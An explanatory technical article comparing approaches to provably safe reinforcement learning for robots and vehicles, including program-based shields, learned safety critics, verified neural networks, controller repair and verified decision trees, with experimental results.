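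If the program can't recover from the new states, a second procedure tries to repair it. Maderbacher and colleagues give the example of a system with one variable, x, that must stay between −3 and 8. The network tries to keep x as high as possible, but the initial program is proved safe only for x between −1 and 2. Following the program forward extends this range to 4. At x = 6 the program would let x rise past the limit, so the repair procedure searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back to the safe range. It finds "down, down" and adds this patch to the program. One more patch extends the range to the limit of 8.

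Maderbacher and colleagues prove that adding states in this way preserves the invariant, so the machine stays safe indefinitely. The guarantee has no error probability because the method assumes a correct model of the machine. The method uses data only to learn where a larger invariant would be useful, and errors in those data can't make the shield unsafe.

If the extra verification takes too long, the program acts as usual, and the computer verifies the refused states in the background or after the run. The network can enter those states on a later attempt.

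## How large a system can the method handle?

Every task in the Revel and Spice experiments involves a simple machine whose state takes only a few numbers to describe. A quadrotor needs at least ten, and a humanoid robot needs dozens. Anderson writes that in both systems, the learning algorithms could handle much more complex machines than the tools that ensure safety could.

### Why more variables make verification harder

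One way to verify a controller is to divide the state space into regions and check each one separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

| State variables | Regions with one cut per variable | Regions with ten intervals per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 36 | 69 billion | 10³⁶ |

A piecewise linear program can need too many rules even if it splits each variable's range only once. If a network has ten inputs and behaves differently for high and low values of each, copying it could take 1,024 linear rules. Revel's five updates produce at most six rules if they follow the pseudocode.

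Methods that map the safe states on a grid need many more than ten intervals per variable. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 points, about 4.9 million, to map the states from which a fallback controller could rescue a vehicle with three state variables. An equally fine grid for ten variables would have about 2 × 10²² points. A computer checking a billion points per second would need more than 600,000 years.

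A verifier can cover many states with a single shape, but simple shapes fit worse as the number of variables grows. If the reachable states form a disc, they fill 79% of the smallest box around them, but a ten-dimensional ball of states fills only 0.25% of its box. The more unreachable states the box contains, the more likely the proof is to fail.

Polyhedra, which can have flat sides at any angle, fit more tightly but may need an enormous number of sides or corners. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this trade-off between how tightly a shape fits and how much computation it takes to check. It uses zonotopes, which resemble boxes with extra pairs of parallel sides. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it can leave out safe options. If the safe options form a triangle, for example, the largest zonotope inside it covers only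 two-thirds of them.

The wrapping effect, which can widen the bounds at every step, also gets worse with more variables. In the worst case, each step makes the box 1.4 times as wide with two variables, twice as wide with four, and four times as wide with 16. After ten such steps, the box is about a thousand times as wide with four variables and a million times as wide with 16.

Some safe manoeuvres are also hard to express with a few linear rules. A hovering quadrotor that starts to fall should increase its thrust, but one that is upside down has to turn over first, because more thrust would drive it into the ground. A linear rule that works near hovering is therefore dangerous when the quadrotor is upside down.

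### Replacing the program with neural networks

Anderson tried Spice on a larger task from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The formulas that Spice uses to model a machine could not represent this robot accurately, and Spice found no safe action from any starting state.

His response was Model-Based Shielding with Safety Critics (MSSC), which builds the whole shield from neural networks. A backup policy g replaces the program, and a safety critic Q replaces the invariant. Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the machine will become unsafe if it takes action a in state s and the backup policy controls it from then on. With f as the main network and δ as the risk limit, the combined controller is

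h(s) = f(s) if Q(s, f(s)) ≤ δ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Train f on the real machine, behind the current shield.
2. Let h control the machine and record what happens.
3. Fit a model of the machine to all the recordings.
4. Inside this model, train the critic and the backup policy together.

In the last step, the backup policy learns to imitate h while keeping its average predicted risk at or below δ. This resembles Revel's projection, but uses a penalty instead of a proof. Learning about danger requires taking unsafe actions, which do no harm inside a model.

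The backup policy might learn to exploit errors in the model and then fail on the real machine. To make this harder, Anderson trains five model networks from different random starting weights. Each simulated step uses one of the five at random, so behavior that exploits errors in only one network usually fails.

### What MSSC gives up

Anderson argues that the states with Q(s, g(s)) ≤ δ form an invariant, which would make the combined controller safe for the same reason as Revel's. But his argument depends on the critic being accurate. Revel's verifier proves that its invariant holds for every state inside it. MSSC has no such check, and its critic learns from a finite number of steps in a model that may be wrong. If the critic underestimates the danger in even one state, the monitor can accept an action that leads to a crash.

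Even a perfect critic would not always be enough. Suppose δ is 1%, and an action has a 1% chance of leading to a state where a crash is certain and otherwise leads to a state with no risk. The monitor accepts the action because its risk is exactly 1%, but one possible next state is outside the supposed invariant. The argument works for a perfect critic if the machine and the backup policy are deterministic, because every action then has a risk of either 0 or 1.

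The limit on average risk leaves another gap because it doesn't cap the risk from each state. If the backup policy is certain to fail from one of 100 equally likely states and is safe from the other 99, its average risk of 1% meets the limit, even though the machine might start in the one bad state.

### Results on four small tasks

Anderson compared MSSC with Spice, CPO and the earlier safety critic on four of Revel's tasks. The table leaves out the earlier critic, which had more violations than MSSC in every task except car following.

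| Task | Violations, CPO | Violations, Spice | Violations, MSSC | Reward, CPO | Reward, Spice | Reward, MSSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 176 | 18 | 33 | 536 | 445 | 564 |
| Noisy road 2D | 172 | 15 | 6 | −55 | −326 | −561 |
| Pendulum | 1,077 | 64 | 29 | −0.005 | −0.371 | −0.043 |
| Road 2D | 78 | 24 | 0 | −50 | −527 | −510 |

MSSC had fewer violations than Spice in three tasks and earned more reward in three. But its reward was far below CPO's on the two road tasks.

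For a fair comparison, Anderson gave MSSC no initial shield, and nearly all its violations happened before it built its first model. Only four happened after that, all in car following. A simple safe controller for the first few episodes might therefore have prevented most of the violations.

Anderson calls these results preliminary. Spice also had far fewer violations here than in its main experiment, where it had 1,211 on the pendulum, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

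All four tasks are small, so they don't show that MSSC can handle larger machines. The evidence that it can is the Safety Gym task, where Anderson reports that MSSC learned a precise model and an accurate critic and backup policy. He gives no violation counts or rewards for this task.

### Checking one path at a time

A neural backup policy can work without a critic. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews methods that, like model predictive shielding, simulate the backup policy from the machine's current or predicted state, which avoids computing all reachable states in real time. The backup policy can be a neural network because the computer only has to check what the policy would do from that state.

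Yun and colleagues use such a fallback in their PS2-RL system. Near a resting state, such as steady flight, the fallback is a linear controller with a proven invariant. Everywhere else, it is a network trained to reach that invariant quickly and safely. At every step, PS2-RL simulates the fallback and corrects the main network's action just enough to keep a safe return to the invariant possible. Only the small invariant around the resting state needs a proof in advance.

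The computation this simulation needs grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables. Going from 10 variables to 36 would therefore multiply it by at most about 47, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop without crossing a 3-metre ceiling, although the top of the loop was half a metre above it. It never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test episodes. Its typical distance from the loop was 0.59 metres with the neural fallback, compared with 1.34 metres with a hand-designed one. From states near the ceiling, the neural fallback could recover in 69.3% of cases and the hand-designed one in 35.5%, which shows how much a simple fallback can restrict the main network.

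Training the fallback took 40 minutes, and training the main network took 12.75 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. But the proof requires an exact model without random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a real drone.

The number of variables is only a rough measure of difficulty. Zhu and colleagues' platoon of cars had 16 variables, more than the quadrotor, but cars in a platoon move much more simply than a drone turning upside down.

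### A robot arm that can always stop

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a formally checked fallback on a real seven-joint robot arm, a Franka FR3, working next to people. Large neural networks trained on human demonstrations controlled the arm, and one of them also accepted instructions in words.

The fallback brakes the arm along the path it was already following. Up to a thousand times a second, a computer calculates the space the arm could occupy before it stops and the space a person could reach in that time. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop and a hand can move at 2 metres per second, the computer has to allow for the hand being up to 0.4 metres from its measured position, plus any measurement error. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm may continue. Otherwise it carries out the last braking motion that passed the check.

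The method works for an arm with many joints because the fallback only has to control how fast the arm moves along a known path. When the task requires contact, the rule limits the impact energy instead. For a fork near a person's face, the limit was 0.001 joules.

The experiments covered sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand and feeding. Most of the feeding tests used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The networks completed the task in 79% of runs without the shield and 80% with it. Every run without the shield broke the safety rule at some point, and no run with it did. There were only 30 runs for each combination of network and task, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, which assumes limits on human speed, measurement error and how far the arm strays from its path.

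Braking also worked better than steering away. In the sorting task, a shield that pushed the arm away from the person succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for braking. The detours took the arm to positions that the demonstrations had not covered, and the network often failed to recover.

In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use a shield that finds a safe region around the arm's current position and restricts the network to actions within it, instead of relying on a stopping motion. The shield has a formal but probabilistic guarantee against collisions. They tested it on two types of arm, in simulation and on hardware, and report less than half the performance loss of an existing shield.

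### Larger robots with weaker guarantees

In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot with 36 state variables had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, and it could not stop partway. A shield that only avoided failure rarely let it complete the jump. Another shield corrected the robot's actions so that it could still cross, land and remain safe afterwards. This second shield succeeded much more often over 1,000 simulated episodes, and the real robot also made the jump.

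Other tests on legged robots show that a shield can run on a large machine without proving it safe. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested a shield on a real four-legged robot crossing a slippery slope. The robot stayed within its limits in four of five runs with the shield, but consistently left them without it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some violations for a humanoid, though far fewer than with ordinary PPO.

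*FAITH* controls a real humanoid with 29 joints. When someone pushes the robot, it tries to regain its balance without hitting nearby boxes. If it can't, it tries to fall away from them. Its shield consists of learned networks and has no formal guarantee, and the hardware tests produced no safety statistics.

A formal proof about a simplified model, a guarantee that holds for disturbances up to a certain size, and a successful hardware test support different conclusions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that such different guarantees should not all be called "safe" without qualification.

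### Safety rules for camera images

Many robots rely on cameras, which makes the safety rule itself hard to write. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 brightness values. "Don't touch the person" is a simple rule about positions, but it has no simple equivalent in terms of those values. A worst-case model would have to include every image the camera could record next, whatever the lighting or the person's clothes.

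Römer and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the network images from two cameras and giving the monitor the measured positions of people and objects. The proof can allow for a hand being 2 centimetres from its measured position, but it does not cover a hand that the sensors miss.

The legged robots also used simpler information for safety. The robot on the slippery slope got its position from an external tracking system, which would not be available on an ordinary street. *FAITH* reduces each laser scan to 64 distances, each to the nearest object in one direction.

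*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that research has increasingly moved towards learned shields, including some that use a network's compressed description of a scene or the meaning of objects. Such shields can express rules that are hard to state in terms of positions. But if a network also learns which scenes are dangerous, safety depends on that network's accuracy, as it does with MSSC's critic.

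### Proposals for more general agents

A household or warehouse robot has to cope with new tasks and surroundings, and nobody can write a complete model of them in advance.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse. These models would be reusable across tasks, and each part would have a measure of its reliability. In an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a specification of the task and a small program describing how the surroundings behave. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise its work. The agent would then act, collect new observations and repeat the process.

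Delgrange's example is a robot delivering packages in a warehouse. If a corridor is blocked, the language model revises the specification and the program, and the robot uses the verified result to find another route. Unlike in Revel, where the verified program controls the machine, the program here describes the world, so a proof about it is useful only if the description is right. The robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier would have to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data.

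That requires a reliable estimate of the model's errors in places the robot has rarely visited. Delgrange writes that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same or that the agent has explored everything. He also suggests building on methods that accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data. Those methods need a lot of data and have worked mainly in small settings with a fixed data set. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and sets out a research agenda without testing a complete system.

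## Is a separate program still needed?

The program makes it possible to prove the combined controller safe, but its invariant limits what the network may do, and Revel's search for new programs took up to seven hours per task. Engineers could avoid these drawbacks by keeping only one of the two controllers. They could prove the network itself safe, or improve the program until it can do the whole job. Both options have become more realistic since Anderson and colleagues published Revel in 2020.

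### Training a network against its worst case

A network is easier to verify if training has already pushed it towards behaviour that a verifier can prove safe. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, present a method of this kind for networks that sit inside ordinary code. (Chaudhuri is also one of Revel's developers.)

Symbolic execution runs code on whole ranges of values and follows every branch that any of those values could take. In a small example from Yang and Chaudhuri, a network turns an input x between −5 and 5 into a number y. If y is at most 1, the code sets z = x + 10. Otherwise it sets z = x − 5. The code is safe if z never exceeds 1, so the network has to output more than 1 for every x.

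Suppose the network's outputs currently lie between −2 and 2. In the branch for y ≤ 1, z lies between 5 and 15, which is up to 14 over the limit. In the other branch, z lies between −10 and 0, which is safe, so the worst-case loss is 14. If training raises the outputs to between 0 and 4, the network is closer to being safe, but the worst-case loss is still 14. Because the loss is flat, gradient descent has no slope to follow toward safer outputs.

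Differentiable symbolic execution (DSE) gives each branch a probability, equal to the share of the range that enters it. At first, three quarters of the outputs are at most 1, so the expected loss is 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. After the change, only a quarter are, and the loss is 3.5. The gradient of this expected loss is

E[∇U] + E[U · ∇ log p],

where U is the loss along a path through the code and p is the probability of that path. E[∇U] makes unsafe paths less harmful. E[U · ∇ log p] makes them less likely, and has the same form as the policy gradient. In the example, the network has no influence on z within a branch, so only E[U · ∇ log p] contributes.

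If the expected loss is exactly zero, the code is provably safe. But DSE estimates the loss from sampled paths, so it can miss a very unlikely unsafe path. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore ran a separate verifier after training. It split the starting states into 10,000 boxes (160,000 for one task) and followed each box through the code.

The five small programs used to test DSE had networks of about 33,000 to over 2 million weights, and training took around 20 seconds. The verifier proved every path safe for three of the programs, and between 70% and 97% for the other two. The four larger test tasks were a thermostat, two vehicles on a racetrack, one aircraft avoiding another, and a cart with a pole. In the first three, the networks had fewer than 9,000 weights and the code ran for 15 or 20 steps. Training took under an hour for the thermostat and about 13 hours for the racetrack. With only 200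 training examples, DSE reached a provably safe share of about 80%.

That is much better than the earlier method used for comparison, but a proof covering 80% of a controller's paths does not verify the whole controller. DSE also learns from recorded examples of what the network should output, so it does not address learning by trial and error, where Revel's problem arises.

### Extending the proof one step at a time

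In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) use a verifier during reinforcement learning. Their model of the machine is also a neural network, so predicting k steps ahead means running the controller and the model k times in a row, which amounts to one very deep network. Existing tools for verifying networks can bound its output, but the bounds get looser as k grows.

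Training starts with a network that an ordinary safe-learning algorithm has produced. The learner first tries to make one step provably safe, then two, and so on up to a target K. At each stage it adds a penalty for any overlap between the predicted states and the unsafe region. Suppose an obstacle occupies the positions from 4 to 5, and the verifier can only show that the robot will be somewhere between 3 and 4.2. One penalty that Wu and colleagues suggest is then

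(4.2 − 4) × (5 − 3) = 0.4.

The verifier's bounds change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce this number. Training can steer the robot further away or find weights that give tighter bounds, so the network becomes easier to verify as it learns.

Training for step 30 can undo what the network learned about step 12, so the learner stores the regions that came close to danger at earlier steps and keeps training on them. If one network can't be proved safe from every starting state, the learner uses it for the starting states where the proof succeeds and trains another for the rest. Zhu and colleagues' search built its program in much the same way, one region at a time.

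Wu and colleagues tested two driving tasks and three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. Their proofs covered up to about ten times as many steps as those of earlier methods, and in simulation the networks stayed safe long after the last proved step. Their example of the intended use is a drone that needs 50 steps to get through a set of obstacles.

The guarantee covers the worst case over the starting states, but only for K steps. The model is also deterministic and does not account for wind or modeling errors, whereas Revel's worst-case model can include both.

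### Repairing a controller that fails

A failed proof is more useful if it shows how to fix the controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called ReachECO. It works on a kind of learned controller that is trained by gradient descent, like a neural network, but ends up as a digital circuit. The circuit divides the state space into a finite number of cells and chooses the same action everywhere in a cell, so a verifier never has to estimate what the controller does between two points.

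ReachECO follows the possible states forward until some of them would become unsafe. It first looks for a different action at the last step. That is often too late, as with the car heading for the cliff, so if no action works, it goes back one step and looks for two safe actions in a row, then back another step, and so on. It also stores regions with no way out, so that later searches can stop as soon as they reach one. In a car-following task, storing these regions cut the average repair time from 163 to 29 seconds.

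Different failures can require different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for one action per cell that fixes all the failures and stays close to the original controller. The procedure then adds the corrections to the circuit and leaves every other cell unchanged. If it finds no consistent repair, it reports "unknown", and the controller has no proof.

Kresse and colleagues repaired every controller they tried that needed it:

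| Task | Time for repair and proof | Cells changed | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, five controllers | 19 s on average | about 13% | Unlimited time |
| Docking, three controllers | 15 to 65 min | 0 to 3,309 | Until docked, over 850 steps |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 42 s | 39 | The run to the goal |

In car following, the repair raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so it improved the controllers rather than making them more conservative. The task was easier than Revel's because the lead car drove at a constant speed. In docking, the repairs did not reduce the reward. One docking controller had been safe in all 1,000 simulated runs but still needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded. Those cells may have contained real dangers that did not appear in the runs, or they may have been safe already but the verifier's analysis was too conservative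 to prove it.

The finished controller needs no monitor or fallback while it runs. Kresse and colleagues compare it to a shield built into the controller in advance. A simple program still helped build the controller by supplying replacement actions. For docking, these came from a backup controller that heads for the docking point at 0.15 metres per second, and for car following they came from full braking.

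For car following, they also retrained ordinary networks on the cases that a verifier had flagged, repeating this until the proof succeeded. This took 1,760 seconds on average and altered about 48% of the controller's decisions. It also required advance knowledge of the states from which a crash is unavoidable. With the same information, ReachECO took 2 seconds and altered about 8%.

### Testing instead of proving

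Curcio and colleagues handled the largest system of the four, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, by replacing the worst-case proof with a statistical one. Their method starts from a small region of states in which a linear controller is provably stable. It trains a network there and tests it in randomly drawn scenarios, adding every failure to the training set and restarting the test. Once the network passes, the method expands the region slightly in one direction.

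The final guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, the network fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A network that fails in exactly 1% of scenarios has a 0.99⁴⁵⁹ chance, or just under 1%, of getting through 459 independent tests without a failure. So 459 tests without a failure are enough, whether the system has four state variables or 12. Most of the computing time goes into finding a network that passes. Training took 2.5 hours for a cart with a pole and 14.3 hours for the quadrotor, each on 1,000 processor cores.

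The method may test many networks, and each test is another chance for an inadequate network to pass by luck. An engineer who wants 99% confidence in the whole process must therefore make each test stricter.

The guarantee is weaker, but the network may operate in a much larger region. For the quadrotor, the tested region was 224 times as large as the region in which the linear controller was provably stable, and for the cart it was six times as large.

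But the guarantee depends on the simulator. Networks from the first stage of training had also passed their tests, though only for the small starting region. When Curcio and colleagues moved them to a more detailed simulator, neither of the two quadrotor networks could complete a simple course, and one crashed. The course may have taken the drone outside the small region, so this doesn't contradict the guarantee. The final networks completed the course and also flew a real quadrotor, even with a large fan blowing at it.

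### How much of the 2020 objection is left

Anderson and colleagues kept the network out of the proof because existing tools couldn't verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour. None of the newer experiments repeats that test, so they don't show how long the same networks would take today. But a verifier can now run inside a training loop. Wu and colleagues did this with ordinary networks, and Kresse and colleagues verified and repaired some controllers in seconds.

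The objection still holds for larger systems. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables and call scaling up "the most important future challenge". The 12-variable quadrotor has a statistical guarantee but no worst-case proof. Manganaris and colleagues see a more basic conflict, since the complexity that makes learned controllers useful also limits confidence in them.

Verified exploration is also harder to achieve this way. All four methods prove or test a controller after some training, and none guarantees that every policy during training is safe. Even at 19 seconds per check, checking a network after each of 100,000 training steps would take 22 days. An engineer could reduce this time by leaving the last verified network in control while a copy trains in the background and is verified only occasionally. But the copy couldn't try its own actions on the machine until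 it had been verified. With a shield, it can try them immediately, within the limits of the invariant.

### Letting the program do the whole job

If the program performs well enough, a network is unnecessary. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning and then uses a verifier to improve them. The trees are up to seven tests deep, and each test compares one state variable with a number.

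Trees like this suit a verifier. The verifier begins with a box containing all the starting states and cuts it along the tree's tests. The tree chooses a single action within each piece, so the verifier can calculate where the piece goes next. It then cuts the resulting pieces along the tests again. If a piece enters the unsafe region, the verifier has found a possible failure.

VESPA (Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation) uses these failures as training material. It starts half of the training episodes some steps before a failure (ten in the pole task), because the tree would learn nothing from starting in the failed state, where the pole is already falling and no action can save it. The other half start normally, so that the tree does not lose its ability to handle ordinary cases. After each round the verifier checks the new tree, and VESPA keeps it only if the proof has not got worse.

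König and colleagues tested this on CartPole, where the cart must also stay on its track, and on MountainCarContinuous, where the car must get out of its valley within 200 steps. For the car, the verifier proves that it reaches its goal, which the paper also calls "safe". For comparison, they ran the same loop without the special starting states.

| | CartPole | MountainCarContinuous |
|---|---|---|
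| Proved before | 63.8 steps | 55.7% of starting regions |
| Proved after VESPA | at least 92.7 steps | 99.6% |
| Proved after the plain loop | at least 85.2 steps | 99.2% |
| Complete proofs, VESPA | 0 of 48 runs | 53 of 60 runs |
| Complete proofs, plain loop | 0 of 48 runs | 46 of 60 runs |
| Return before and after VESPA | 496 and 423 | 84 and 92 |
| Typical time per check | 180 s | 23 s |

The CartPole figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs. A step in this task lasts 0.02 seconds, so 92.7 steps are less than two seconds of balancing. That is a short period to cover in a proof for a task with only four state variables, but it is about nine times as long as the ten steps that Bastani and colleagues proved for their CartPole trees in 2018.

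The counterexamples clearly save time in CartPole, where VESPA needed two rounds to match the plain loop's result after ten. In the mountain car task the difference is smaller, and the 60 runs come from only six different trees. Much of the gain there comes from training longer and using the verifier to select which trees to keep.

### A high score is not a proof

König and colleagues also verified six CartPole trees selected for scoring at least 490 out of 500. The score counts the steps before the first failure, so it measures exactly what the safety rule requires. They could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped after 27.

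König and colleagues found actual failures for two of them. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. It would almost certainly pass a statistical test like the one for the quadrotor, and rightly so, since its failure rate is far below 1%. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the machine starts. Across a fleet with a million starts a day, this tree would fail about once every eight days.

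These failures also show that a controller isn't safe just because it is simple enough for people to read, so a program needs a proof just as a network does. Someone can follow every test in a small tree and still miss the few starting states from which a long chain of reasonable actions ends badly.

### Do programs perform as well as networks?

In CartPole, the trees scored 496 out of 500 before the repair, so even a perfect network could add only four points. The repair lowered the score by 73 points on average, although König and colleagues suspect this happened because their training episodes ended after 200 steps, while the score counts up to 500.

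There is little evidence for harder tasks. König and colleagues say that trees were competitive on several benchmarks in earlier work, but their own experiments include no network. Kresse and colleagues report that circuits of the kind they repair have matched conventional networks on difficult simulated tasks, including a humanoid. Those circuits were trained without any proof, so the result doesn't show that a provable controller can control a humanoid.

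Direct comparisons mostly favour networks. In Zhu and colleagues' 15 problems, the program alone was always slower than the shielded network. Curcio and colleagues compared their networks with the linear controller that had the mathematical proof, using a real cart with a pole. Starting 20 centimetres from the target, the linear controller took the whole 20-second run to settle. A network trained without noise took 14 seconds, and one trained with noise took 1.4 seconds. The linear controller also failed to fly the quadrotor around its course with the fan on, while both networks succeeded. But a single linear rule is about the simplest program possible, and a program with several regions might have done better.

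A tree's structure also limits the rules it can express. A tree seven tests deep can use at most seven variables for each decision, so on a quadrotor with 12 it always leaves out at least five. Because each test uses only one variable, a tree can only approximate the slanted boundary of a rule such as "push if the angle plus half the speed exceeds 0.1" with a staircase of many small tests. A deeper tree can do this more accurately, but it also cuts the verifier's boxes into more pieces, and memory was already the limit in CartPole.

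### Comparing the three routes

An engineer can therefore combine a network with a program, verify the network itself, or use a program alone.

| | Network with program | Verified network | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Worst case, for unlimited time if the program has an invariant; covers every network during training | Worst case for a limited number of steps, for unlimited time in one small task, or statistical | Worst case, for unlimited time if the program has an invariant |
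| Performance | Usually better than the program, but the invariant can hold the network back | No overrides; in car following and docking, repair cost no reward | Good on simple tasks; slower than a shielded network in all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' problems |
| Cost while running | Network, monitor and sometimes the program; 2% to 21% extra time in Zhu and colleagues' examples | Network only, or a circuit with a small addition | Lowest; at most seven comparisons for the trees above |
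| After retraining the network | Nothing, as far as safety is concerned | Verify again, and repair again if the proof fails | There is no network, but any change to the program needs a new proof |

A shield makes the biggest practical difference when the network is retrained. Suppose a company retrains its robots' network every night. It would have time to verify each new version, whether the check takes 19 seconds or, as for docking, 65 minutes. But if the check ends without a proof, the company has to keep yesterday's network or find out what went wrong. With a shield, it can install the new network immediately.

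If the network rarely changes and the machine is small, verifying the network directly avoids the need for a monitor and the limits of a program's invariant. The two approaches can also be combined, with a verified network serving as the fallback in a shield while the main network keeps learning without a proof.
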